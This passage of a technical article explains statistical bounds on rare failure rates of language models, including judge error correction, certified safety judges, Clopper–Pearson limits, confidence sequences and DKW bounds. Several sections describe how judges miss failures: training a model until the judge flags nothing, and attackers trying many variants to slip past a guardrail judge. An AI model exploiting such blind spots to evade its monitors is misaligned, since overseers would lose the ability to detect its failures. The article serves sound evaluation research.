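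*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same relation for correct answers and concludes that the raw rate is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. (The two kinds of error could also cancel by coincidence.)

If a model has $p$ = 0.1% and a judge has $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 1%, then out of 100,000 answers, 100 are failures and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless answers. The flagged rate is 1.09%, eleven times the true failure rate, and 92% of the flags are false. The judge would flag 1% of answers even if the model never failed.

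If $s$ and $f$ are known, solving the equation recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

When failures are rare, the formula is very sensitive to errors in $f$. If the evaluator in the example believed that $f$ was 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give a failure rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate. With 1.1%, it would give a negative number. Measuring $f$ to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 human-labeled harmless answers.

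*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) handles these errors by estimating both error rates from human-labelled answers and giving confidence intervals that include the uncertainty of those estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many judge labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects the pass mark. To test whether the true failure rate is below a target $t$, it compares the flagged rate with $f + (s-f)t$. In the example, a target of 0.1% becomes a pass mark of 1.089%, while a model that never fails has a flagged rate of 1%. Because these two rates are so close, it would take roughly 170,000 samples to give such a model a 90% chance of passing at an alpha of 0.01, even with $f$ and $s$ known exactly.

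An upper bound on $p$ doesn't require $f$ at all. Since $f(1-p)$ can't be negative, $q$ is at least $sp$, and so

$$p \le \frac{q}{s}$$

Both $q$ and $s$ are estimates, so the evaluator needs an upper bound on $q$ and a lower bound on $s$. Either bound can be wrong, so the evaluator has to split alpha between them. Suppose the judge flags none of 1,024 answers, and in a separate test it flags 90 of 100 known failures. With an alpha of 0.005 for each bound, $q$ is at most 0.52% and $s$ is at least 80%, so the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.65%. With a perfect judge, it would have been 0.45%.

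This bound counts every false alarm as a possible failure, so with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, it can't reliably fall below about 1.1%, however many answers the evaluator samples. People can lower it by reading the flagged answers and rejecting the false alarms. In the example, they would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000, and the remaining 90 flags would give an estimated bound of 0.09% / 0.9 = 0.1%, before allowing for sampling error.

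Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an evaluator who treats imperfect labels as the truth measures how often the judge agrees with the annotator rather than how often the judge is correct. An evaluator who knows the human error rates can correct for them, provided that humans and the judge make mistakes independently for a given type of answer. Independence is doubtful for borderline answers, which are likely to confuse both.

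### What certified judges guarantee

Two papers from November 2026 give guarantees for the judges themselves. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound how often a judge gives the wrong verdict on new prompt–answer pairs. They fine-tune an existing safety classifier on labelled examples and compute the bound from the same examples. Reusing the examples would normally make the bound invalid, because a model can memorise its training data. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this by adding a term to the bound that grows with the complexity of what the model learned.

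Lamb and colleagues measure complexity as the number of bits $L$ needed to write down the fine-tuning changes. If the judge's error rate is $\hat{E}$ on $n$ training examples and $E$ on new ones, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

$$\hat{E}\ln\frac{\hat{E}}{E} + (1-\hat{E})\ln\frac{1-\hat{E}}{1-E} \;\le\; \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\alpha}}{n}$$

The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are, so they must be close when the description is short and the sample is large. The largest $E$ that satisfies the inequality is the certified limit. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, took at least 800,000 bits to describe and gave a limit of 100% in every case. Lamb and colleagues therefore restricted the changes to a few numbers and rounded them coarsely. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the numbers and their common scale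 fit into 80 bits.

They tested five judges with up to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, at an alpha of 0.05:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Errors on test data | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (answers to jailbreak attempts) | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts only) | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts and answers) | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails (answers) | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

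The limits are close to the measured error rates with hundreds of thousands of examples but loose with small datasets, where a plain test set can give a tighter one. On Egida, the smallest judge had a certified limit of 36.7% and made errors on 16.8% of the 196 test examples. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, to that test result alone gives a 95% limit of about 25.5%. The PAC-Bayes approach has the advantage of not requiring any labelled data to be set aside.

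The guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and future pairs are independent draws from the same distribution, so the model that writes the answers, its decoding settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts must stay the same. If any of them changes, the judge needs a new certificate, which takes one pass over newly labelled data.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) bounds the share of attacks that a judge misses, which is a more useful quantity for rare failures. This share is $1-s$, so the guarantee gives the lower bound on sensitivity needed for the division by $s$. The method searches for a better system prompt without changing the judge's parameters.

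The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests them on separate labelled attacks. It computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on each candidate's missed-attack rate, with an alpha of 0.10 divided by 20. Among the candidates whose bound meets the target, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless cases. The target is hard to meet on small datasets. With the 149 certification attacks in one dataset, a candidate could miss at most 5, or 3.4%, and still meet a target of 10%. A second method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts based on test results. It reveals only limited information about each test, to stop the search from overfitting to the certification data.

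Jawad and colleagues used two datasets of prompt injections, one of leaked system prompts and one of disclosed personal information. CRISP found a certified prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings and CPS in eight, and every certified prompt met its target on the test data. They repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of one dataset with a target of 20%. CRISP certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target on the test data.

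Low miss rates came with false alarms. With a target miss rate of 10%, the CRISP prompt for GPT-5.4-mini missed 1% of the attacks in the larger prompt-injection dataset but also blocked 22% of harmless inputs. If such a judge were used to score rare failures, people would have to check its flags. For the two tasks in which the judge reads a model's answers, Jawad and colleagues report results only for a target of 30%, which guarantees a sensitivity of just 70%.

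### Why rare failures can escape a certified judge

A judge can have a low average error rate and still miss every rare failure. If a model fails in 0.1% of its answers, a judge that labels every answer safe is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero. The limits of Lamb and colleagues are 17% or more, so a judge could be within them and still miss every failure of a model whose failure rate is below the limit.

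A bound on sensitivity is better, but sensitivity is still an average over the failures in the labelled data. At a failure rate of 0.1%, collecting 100 failures by random sampling requires labelling about 100,000 answers. Evaluators will be tempted to use failures from older models or successful attacks instead, and a judge may do worse on the failures of the model under test than on those. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another.

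*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges were on average only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests on 6,442 answers with human labels. The paper attributes this partly to attacks that produce distorted text and partly to models whose style differs from the answers used to validate the judge. The judges mostly overestimated how often attacks succeeded, which would make an upper bound too high. But the paper notes that some response styles can cause judges to miss harmful answers, which would make the bound too low.

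Training can create the same problem. Suppose a model fails in 1% of its answers and a judge catches 90% of those failures. The developer trains the model until the judge finds no more failures, which removes exactly the ones it can detect. The model still fails in 0.1% of its answers, but the judge misses all of these failures, so its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to zero. If an evaluator then draws 100,000 answers, sees no flags and divides the upper bound on the flag rate by the old sensitivity, the resulting 99% bound on the failure rate will be about 0.005%, a twentieth of the true rate.

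Attackers search for such blind spots. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover adaptive attackers, but they also tested attackers who could try up to 100 variants of each attack. At least one variant got past a judge with a conventionally optimised prompt in 80% of cases. With the CRISP prompt and a target of 10%, the rate was 7% or less, but the test used only 30 attacks.

People can check for failures that the judge misses by reading a random sample of the answers it did not flag. The protocol in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* includes such random audits. They require no assumption about the judge's sensitivity, but they need large samples when failures are rare. If people read 1,000 unflagged answers and find no failures, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged answers is 0.46%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 46,000 answers,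 again with no failures.

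## Bounding the probability of a yes-or-no failure

The limit of 0.45% after 1,024 answers without a failure is a Clopper–Pearson bound. It depends only on the number of answers $n$, the number of failures $S$ and the chosen alpha. It assumes that the answers are independent and that each fails with the same probability $p$, and it does not account for scorer errors.

### From the binomial tail to a limit

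Under these assumptions $S$ follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing $s$ failures or fewer is

$$\Pr[S \le s] = \sum_{k=0}^{s} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This chance falls as $p$ rises, because a model that fails often is unlikely to produce only a few failures. After seeing $s$ failures, the evaluator discards every value of $p$ that would make $s$ or fewer failures less likely than alpha. The upper limit $U$ is the largest value left, where the sum equals alpha.

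With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, and the equation has a simple solution:

$$(1-U)^n = \alpha, \qquad U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For $n$ = 1,024, an alpha of 0.01 and no failures, $U$ is 1 − 0.01<sup>1/1024</sup>, or about 0.45%. For other failure counts, a computer solves the equation numerically. One failure raises $U$ to 0.65%, and ten raise it to 1.96%, twice the observed rate of 0.98%.

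*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof that the matching lower limit is wrong with probability at most alpha, and the same argument works for the upper limit. The upper limit is wrong only when the count is so low that the evaluator discards the true $p$. Let $s^*$ be the highest count at which this happens, so that the evaluator makes the mistake exactly when $S \le s^*$. The probability of this is below alpha, because otherwise the evaluator would not discard $p$ at $s^*$. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for any sample size.

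The real chance of error is usually smaller than alpha, because the number of failures can only be a whole number. Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of its answers. With 1,024 samples, the limit is wrong only if there are no failures, which has a 0.59% chance of happening. For a model that fails in 0.3% of its answers, the limit can't be wrong, because it is never lower than 0.45%.

In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) removes this slack by using a random number $w$ between 0 and 1 in the calculation, and proves that no other valid limit is tighter. With no failures, the limit becomes $1-(\alpha/w)^{1/n}$, which is 0.38% if $w$ is 0.5. But this method would be hard to defend in a safety report, because two evaluators with identical data would publish different limits, and one who drew a $w$ of 0.01 or less would report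 a limit of zero.

### The same limit as a beta quantile

Scholten and colleagues write the bound in a form that software can compute directly:

$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

Here $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with shape parameters $a$ and $b$, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1.

We can show that this equals the binomial limit by drawing $n$ random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting those below $p$ as failures. The count is binomial, as before. It is at most $s$ exactly when the $(s+1)$th smallest number is above $p$, and that number follows a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s$. The binomial tail is therefore the chance that this beta variable exceeds $p$, which equals $\alpha$ when $p$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile. In Python's SciPy library, `beta.ppf(0.99, S + 1, n - S)` returns the 99% limit. If every answer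 fails, the limit is 1.

Published limits can differ because some authors also compute a lower limit. Nazeri and colleagues give each limit half of alpha, which would raise the upper limit from 0.45% to 0.52%. Scholten and colleagues point out that an evaluator who needs only the upper limit can use all of alpha for it. The lower limit gives little information about rare failures because it stays at zero until the first failure appears, which is why Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of answers instead.

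### What the 99% refers to

The 0.45% is an upper limit on how often the model fails, and the 99% is how often the procedure gives a correct limit. For a given prompt and settings, the failure probability is fixed, but the limit changes from run to run because the samples do.

Suppose 1,000 evaluators each draw 1,024 answers from the model that fails 0.5% of the time. About six of them will see no failures and report a limit of 0.45%, which is too low. The rest will report valid limits of 0.65% or more. The six cannot tell that they were unlucky. As Voráček notes, a confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual estimate once it has been computed, so the 99% does not apply to their individual results.

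An evaluator needs a Bayesian calculation to say there is a 99% chance that this particular model fails in at most 0.45% of its answers. The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the evaluator believed about $p$ before the test, and updates it with the data. A uniform prior treats all values of $p$ as equally likely and leads to a beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $n-S+1$. This is the distribution the Clopper–Pearson bound would use if the test had one more clean answer. The Jeffreys prior, also common, puts more weight near 0 and 1.

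Many researchers use a normal approximation instead. For a one-sided 99% limit, they take the observed rate $\hat p = S/n$ and add $2.33\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. The four methods give these upper limits for 1,024 answers:

| Failures | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.32% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.65% | 0.65% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
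| 10 | 1.96% | 1.96% | 1.89% | 1.69% |
| 100 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 11.9% |

The choice of method hardly matters when there are 100 failures, but when there are none, the normal approximation gives an upper limit of zero on the failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% produces 1,024 answers without a failure 13% of the time, so for this model a limit that should be wrong in 1% of runs is wrong in 13%.

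The Jeffreys limit is more reasonable, but its error rate can also exceed alpha. At a true failure rate of 0.33%, it is too low in 3.4% of runs. The uniform prior describes a model trained to refuse poorly, since it gives even odds that the model fails more than half the time, but it errs toward overstating the failure rate. When there are few failures, the prior strongly affects the limit, so a developer who strongly believed beforehand that the model was safe could get a very low limit from very few samples.

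### How many samples a target takes

To plan a test, the evaluator solves the zero-failure formula for $n$. Certifying that $p$ is below a target $t$, if no failures occur, takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-t)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{t}$$

At an alpha of 0.01, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 4.6:

| Target failure rate | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
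| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.9% requires only 50% more samples, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of alpha, whereas lowering the target failure probability tenfold requires ten times as many.

A plan that allows no failures can reject a good model. Suppose the target is 1 in 10,000 and the model's true rate is 1 in 100,000. The model has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 46,050 answers, and a single failure pushes the limit above the target. With about 84,100 answers, the limit stays below the target for up to two failures, and the same model passes 95% of the time. Evaluators who expect an occasional failure should plan for the larger sample, since extending a test after a bad result causes other problems.

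### What a small failure probability allows

If a model fails with probability 0.45%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent queries is

$$1 - (1-0.0045)^{1000} \approx 99\%$$

This follows from the definition of the limit, which is the failure probability at which 1,024 answers would include at least one failure 99% of the time. A test of $n$ answers with no failures therefore can't rule out a model that is almost certain to fail at least once in its next $n$ uses. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) raises the same concern about agents and other systems that query a model repeatedly, because small risks per query can add up.

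Suppose a company wants to show that the chance of any failure in its next 1,000 queries is at most 1%. The failure probability per query must then be below about 1 in 100,000, and certifying that takes about 458,000 clean test answers. The number of test answers needed grows in proportion to the number of queries covered, at about 458 per query. The true failure probability may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

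### Many questions at once

A benchmark usually has many questions, each with its own failure probability. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,024 answers to each of 400 questions and computes a 99% limit for each question. On average, up to four of the limits will be wrong. If the samples for different questions are independent, the chance that all 400 limits are correct can be as low as 2%.

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of limits, as already suggested for testing several configurations. Here it gives 0.01/400 = 0.000025 for each question. The chance that at least one limit is wrong can't be greater than the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 1%, even if the samples for different questions depend on one another. For a question with no failures, the limit rises from 0.45% to 1.03%. Restoring the 0.45% limit would take about 2,360 answers per question.

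An evaluator who cares only about the average failure probability over the 400 questions can pool the answers. If none of the 409,600 answers fails, the 99% limit on the average is 0.0011%, roughly 900 times lower than the corrected limit for a single question.

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that every answer has the same failure probability, so pooling answers to different questions needs a justification. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, prove that at ordinary confidence levels the upper limit is also valid for an average of unequal probabilities, except when all but one of the trials fail. For a given average, seeing no failures is most likely when all the questions have the same failure probability, so in that case differences between questions only make the bound more cautious.

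Mattner and Tasto also show that several earlier papers were wrong to assume the same of the lower limit, which is slightly too high when there is exactly one failure. At an alpha of 0.01, this reduces the confidence only from 99% to about 98.995%.

The average can hide a question with a much higher failure rate. An average of 0.0011% could mean that the model never fails on 399 questions and fails 0.45% of the time on the last one. An attacker who found that question would ask it repeatedly.

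No single question's failure probability can be more than 400 times the average. If all 409,600 answers are clean, the pooled limit therefore guarantees that every question's failure probability is below 0.45%, a tighter limit than Bonferroni's 1.03%. After four failures anywhere in the pool, the pooled limit for each question rises to 1.13%, while Bonferroni still gives 1.03% for every question without a failure. The evaluator has to choose between the two methods before seeing the results, or split alpha between them.

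### Stopping when the count looks good

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of samples in advance. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify a failure rate below 1% and draws 459 answers, but one of them fails. They extend the test to 662 answers, where one failure is acceptable. If a second answer fails, they extend it to 838, then to 1,001 after a third failure and 1,157 after a fourth.

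Each calculation is correct on its own. But a model with a failure rate just above 1% gets five chances to pass, so it passes about 2.7% of the time instead of 1%. Further extensions raise this probability.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, illustrate the problem with 10,000 simulated experiments. The share of experiments in which an ordinary 95% interval has missed the true value at least once rises above the promised 5% as data come in. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn of the same problem when an evaluator stops a benchmark once the estimate looks accurate enough. But Voráček points out that an evaluator who keeps to the planned sample and then finds it too small has already used up alpha and can't carry out another test.

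An evaluator who needs only a few looks at the data can plan them in advance and divide alpha among them. With three planned looks, the first at 1,024 answers, finding no failures at that look gives a limit of 0.56% instead of 0.45%.

### Limits that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence gives a new limit $U_t$ after every sample $t$, and the chance that any of these limits is ever wrong is at most alpha:

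$$\Pr[\,p \le U_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1\,] \ge 1-\alpha$$

The evaluator can watch the results come in and stop at any point. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) contrasts this with ordinary confidence intervals, which require fixing the sample size or stopping rule before anyone sees the data.

Voráček describes two ways to build such a sequence for yes-or-no outcomes. The simpler one recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound only when the sample size doubles. At $2^k$ samples it uses $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ in place of $\alpha$, and these shares add up to $\alpha$ because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. At 1,024 ($2^{10}$) samples, the share is $\alpha/110$ and the limit after a run with no failures is 0.90%. The limit stays there until 2,048 samples, when it drops to 0.46%.

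The other method uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value of $p$, a gambler bets on whether the next answer will fail, at odds that make the game fair if $p$ is the true failure probability. The gambler divides the money between the two outcomes according to the failure rate observed so far. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler in a fair game ever has 100 times the starting money is at most 1 in 100. If the gambler gets that rich, the game was probably not fair, so the evaluator discards that value of $p$. After $n$ clean answers, the gambler's money has grown by a factor of about

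$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

With 1,024 clean answers this exceeds 100 for every $p$ above 0.84%, which becomes the limit.

*Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) examines an older method by the statistician Herbert Robbins, which averages over possible failure probabilities using weights the evaluator chooses. For the same data, equal weights give a limit of 1.12%, and weights that follow the Jeffreys prior give 0.84%, the same as the betting method.

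For clean runs, being able to stop at any time requires about twice as many samples. The betting method takes about 2,000 clean answers to reach a bound of 0.45%, compared with 1,024 for a fixed sample. Howard and colleagues similarly find that one of their confidence sequences stays less than twice as wide as ordinary confidence intervals over a very large range of sample sizes.

In return, the evaluator can stop early when the result is clear. In randomized smoothing, the image-classifier method this framework's statistics come from, researchers usually test 100,000 noisy copies of each image. In one of Voráček's experiments, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image met a given standard of robustness, compared with 1,976 for an earlier method that divides alpha equally among four planned sample sizes. Similarly, if a language model fails in 10% of its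 answers and the target is 1%, the evaluator can stop after a small fraction of the planned samples.

Some sequences are poorly suited to rare failures. Mohandas uses one in a system that samples answers to a user's prompt until it can tell whether the failure probability is within a set budget, and returns an answer only if it can certify that it is. The formula builds on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. After 1,024 answers with no failures, it gives an upper limit of 6.1% on the failure probability. Certifying a limit of 1% would take about 40,000 such answers, while the betting method needs about 850.

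Hsu and Shekhar build confidence sequences for a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results to choose each next question so that the interval shrinks faster. On some of their datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate rules.

### Dependent samples and shifting cutoffs

A confidence sequence lets the evaluator choose when to stop, but it still assumes independent samples. Suppose a provider stores answers to save computation and returns each one eight times. The evaluator's 1,024 answers then contain only 128 independent ones, and the correct limit after a clean run is 3.5% rather than 0.45%. The evaluator can't detect this from the failure count alone, though an unusual number of identical long answers would be a warning.

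The problem is less serious if the provider updates the model halfway through the test. The answers no longer share one failure probability, but by Mattner and Tasto's result the limit still holds for the average failure probability over the whole sample. If half of the answers came from the new version, that version's failure probability could be up to twice the limit, or 0.90%.

Evaluators can also go wrong by changing what counts as a failure after seeing the scores. Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 1, the plan was to count scores of 0.75 or more as failures, and three answers reach that level. The evaluator then raises the cutoff until no failures remain and reports an upper limit of 0.45% on the failure rate. This limit is still valid for the new cutoff. There is a highest cutoff that the model reaches in more than 0.45% of its answers. The reported limit can be wrong only if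 none of the 1,024 sampled answers reached that cutoff, and the chance of this is below 1%. But the limit now covers only the worst answers, so it will mislead readers who expect the original definition.

The guarantee no longer holds when the evaluator compares several cutoffs and reports whichever limit looks best, regardless of the count. Suppose the judge has four possible cutoffs, and the true rates of reaching them are just above 0.45%, 0.65%, 0.82% and 0.98%. At least one of the four limits will then be wrong in about 2.4% of runs. Dividing alpha by four restores the guarantee if the cutoffs were fixed in advance.

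CRISP, a search method from Jawad and colleagues, keeps rewriting a judge's prompt, so it has no fixed list of prompts to test. For each new prompt, it first computes a Clopper–Pearson limit on the training data, and it uses the protected certification data only if that limit meets the target. If the certification data give a lower limit than the training data, the check tells the search only that it succeeded. Otherwise, the check returns a rounded estimate, which uses up part of a budget. The search must stop when the budget runs out.

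## Bounding graded scores

A Clopper–Pearson bound needs a count of failures, so an evaluator with graded scores has to choose a cutoff and ignore how far each answer lies above or below it. If the cutoff is 0.4, an answer that reproduces half of a private letter counts the same as one that reproduces all of it. The other bounds from Scholten and colleagues use the scores themselves and are all derived from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality of 1956.

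### The DKW inequality

The cumulative distribution function $F(x)$ is the chance that a random answer scores at most $x$. Nobody knows $F$, but the sampled scores give an estimate, the empirical distribution function:

$$F_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{X_i \le x\}$$

$F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that scored $x$ or less. If 922 of 1,024 answers score at most 0.2, then $F_n(0.2)$ is about 0.90. Plotted against $x$, $F_n$ is a step function that rises to 1, with a step at each score in the sample.

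The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the staircase can rise above the true curve at any point:

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_x \big(F_n(x) - F(x)\big) > \epsilon\Big] \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

The supremum, written sup, is the largest gap over all values of $x$. As Reeve (2024) recounts in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a weaker version in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. Massart's proof left out large values of alpha. Reeve's proof includes them, but they don't arise at 99% confidence.

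The inequality requires no assumption about the model, because the shape of $F$ hardly affects the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Replacing every score with its true percentile stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis but leaves the vertical gaps unchanged. For a continuous score, these percentiles are uniformly distributed whatever the model. Ties, such as many answers that score exactly 0, can only make the largest gap smaller.

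To get a bound, set the right side equal to alpha and solve for the margin, which gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, $F(x)$ is then at least $F_n(x) - \epsilon$ for every $x$. Since the chance of scoring above $x$ is $1 - F(x)$,

$$\Pr[X > x] \;\le\; M_{\text{gen}}(x) = 1 - F_n(x) + \epsilon$$

The bound holds for all thresholds at once because the inequality limits the largest gap, and therefore every other gap. An evaluator can pick the most worrying threshold after seeing the scores and quote the bound there without correcting for that choice. In their appendix, Scholten and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a separate guarantee for each threshold, but the simultaneous guarantee is stronger because separate guarantees can fail in different runs.

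Hoeffding's inequality gives exactly the same $\epsilon$ for the share of answers above a single threshold, so bounding the shares at all thresholds at once does not require a larger $\epsilon$.

### When to fix a threshold instead

For $n$ = 1,024 and an alpha of 0.01, $\epsilon$ is about 4.7%. Since $F_n$ is never more than 1, $M_{\text{gen}}$ cannot fall below 4.7%, even if every sampled answer scores 0. A Clopper–Pearson bound at one threshold chosen in advance can reach 0.45%:

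| Answers above the threshold, out of 1,024 | Clopper–Pearson | $M_{\text{gen}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.96% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| 512 | 53.7% | 54.7% |

The DKW margin has the same width everywhere, so it must be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling noise is greatest. With 1,024 samples, an observed share has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points if the true share is 50%, but only 0.2 points if it is 0.5%.

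Narrowing the margin to $\epsilon$ by drawing more samples takes $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\epsilon^2)$ of them, or about 23,000 for a margin of 1% and 2.3 million for 0.1%. Clopper–Pearson gives upper limits of 1% and 0.1% with only 459 and 4,603 samples, if every answer is clean.

An evaluator who can choose a threshold in advance should turn the scores into yes-or-no outcomes and use Clopper–Pearson. This also works for a short list of thresholds if alpha is divided among them. A judge that scores in steps of 0.25 has only four possible thresholds. If none of 1,024 answers exceeds any of them, the corrected upper limit on the chance of exceeding each one is 0.58%. With 100 thresholds, the limit rises only to 0.90%. Each limit also holds for every higher threshold, because the chance of exceeding a threshold cannot increase as the threshold rises.

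$M_{\text{gen}}$ is better when the evaluator wants the whole curve and cares about its middle. Where half the answers exceed the threshold, the grid of 100 gives a limit of 55.8%, compared with 54.7% for $M_{\text{gen}}$. Reeve also proves a compromise band that holds at all thresholds and narrows in the tails, with a tuning constant that the evaluator must set in advance. With the constant at 1.05, the limit is about 1.5% when none of 1,024 answers exceeds the threshold, but the margin in the middle grows to 7.4 percentage points.

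The DKW band can also bound quantiles and the average of the worst outcomes, and *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses a two-sided version for both. The band works fairly well for quantiles. For example, if at most two of 1,024 answers score above $x$, then with 99% confidence at least 95% of all answers score $x$ or less. At this sample size, the band is nearly useless for the average score of the worst 5% of answers, because the margin allows 4.7% of answers to score 1 without appearing in the sample. The upper bound on that average therefore can't be below about 0.95.

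### Anderson's bound on the mean

For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area above the distribution function:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = 1 - \int_0^1 F(x)\,dx$$

If every answer scores 0.3, for instance, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.3, and the area above it is 0.3, which is the mean score. A lower curve has more area above it, so a lower limit on $F$ gives an upper limit on the mean. The statistician T. W. Anderson published this argument in 1969.

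Scholten and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 at points $0 = \tau_0 \le \tau_1 \le \dots \le \tau_K = 1$ and write $\delta_i = \tau_{i+1} - \tau_i$ for the widths. Within each piece, $F$ is at least as high as at the left end, and by DKW it is at least $F_n - \epsilon$ there. Adding up the pieces gives

$$M_\mu = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i\big(F_n(\tau_i) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

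The widths add up to 1, so $\epsilon$ comes out of the sum. What remains is the sample mean after rounding each score up to the next division point. With 100 equal pieces, the rounding adds at most 0.01. If the division points include every observed score, it adds nothing, and

$$M_\mu = \bar X + \epsilon$$

The paper states that this bound holds with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, but the actual guarantee is stronger. The margin comes from the two-sided DKW inequality, which splits $\alpha$ between an upper and a lower limit, so the upper limit alone is wrong with probability at most $\alpha/2$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound holds with probability at least 99.5%, rather than the stated 98%. An evaluator who needs only the upper limit at 99% can replace $\ln(2/\alpha)$ with $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which reduces the margin from 0.051 to 0.047.

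With that change, the formula is exactly Hoeffding's bound on the mean, so using the distribution function has not yet improved the bound. The improvement comes from clipping $F_n(x) - \epsilon$, which can be negative for low $x$. Probabilities can't be negative, so Anderson's bound replaces the negative values with 0. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) proves that the clipped bound is never looser than Hoeffding's.

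The benefit of clipping depends on the lowest scores. If every answer shares enough words with the reference to score at least 0.4, the margin shrinks from 0.047 to 0.028 or less. If more than 5% of answers score exactly 0, which is common when the scorer checks for a secret, there is nothing to clip. Learned-Miller and Thomas state that Anderson's bound is strictly tighter at any alpha up to 0.5, but the two bounds are equal when every score in the sample is 0.

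### Tighter bounds on the mean

Hoeffding's margin is the same for all samples, so it must be wide enough for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half 1. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with a margin that depends on the sample variance $V_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] \le \bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

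This is an empirical Bernstein bound. The last term accounts for not knowing the true variance, and it shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. With 1,024 samples and $\alpha = 0.01$, this term is 0.012. The total margin is then smaller than Hoeffding's if the standard deviation is below about 0.35.

The betting game used earlier for yes-or-no outcomes also works for graded scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up a separate game for each candidate mean $m$. To test whether $m$ is too high, a gambler bets on low scores, and each answer multiplies the gambler's money by

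$$1 + \lambda\,(m - X_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \frac{1}{1-m}$$

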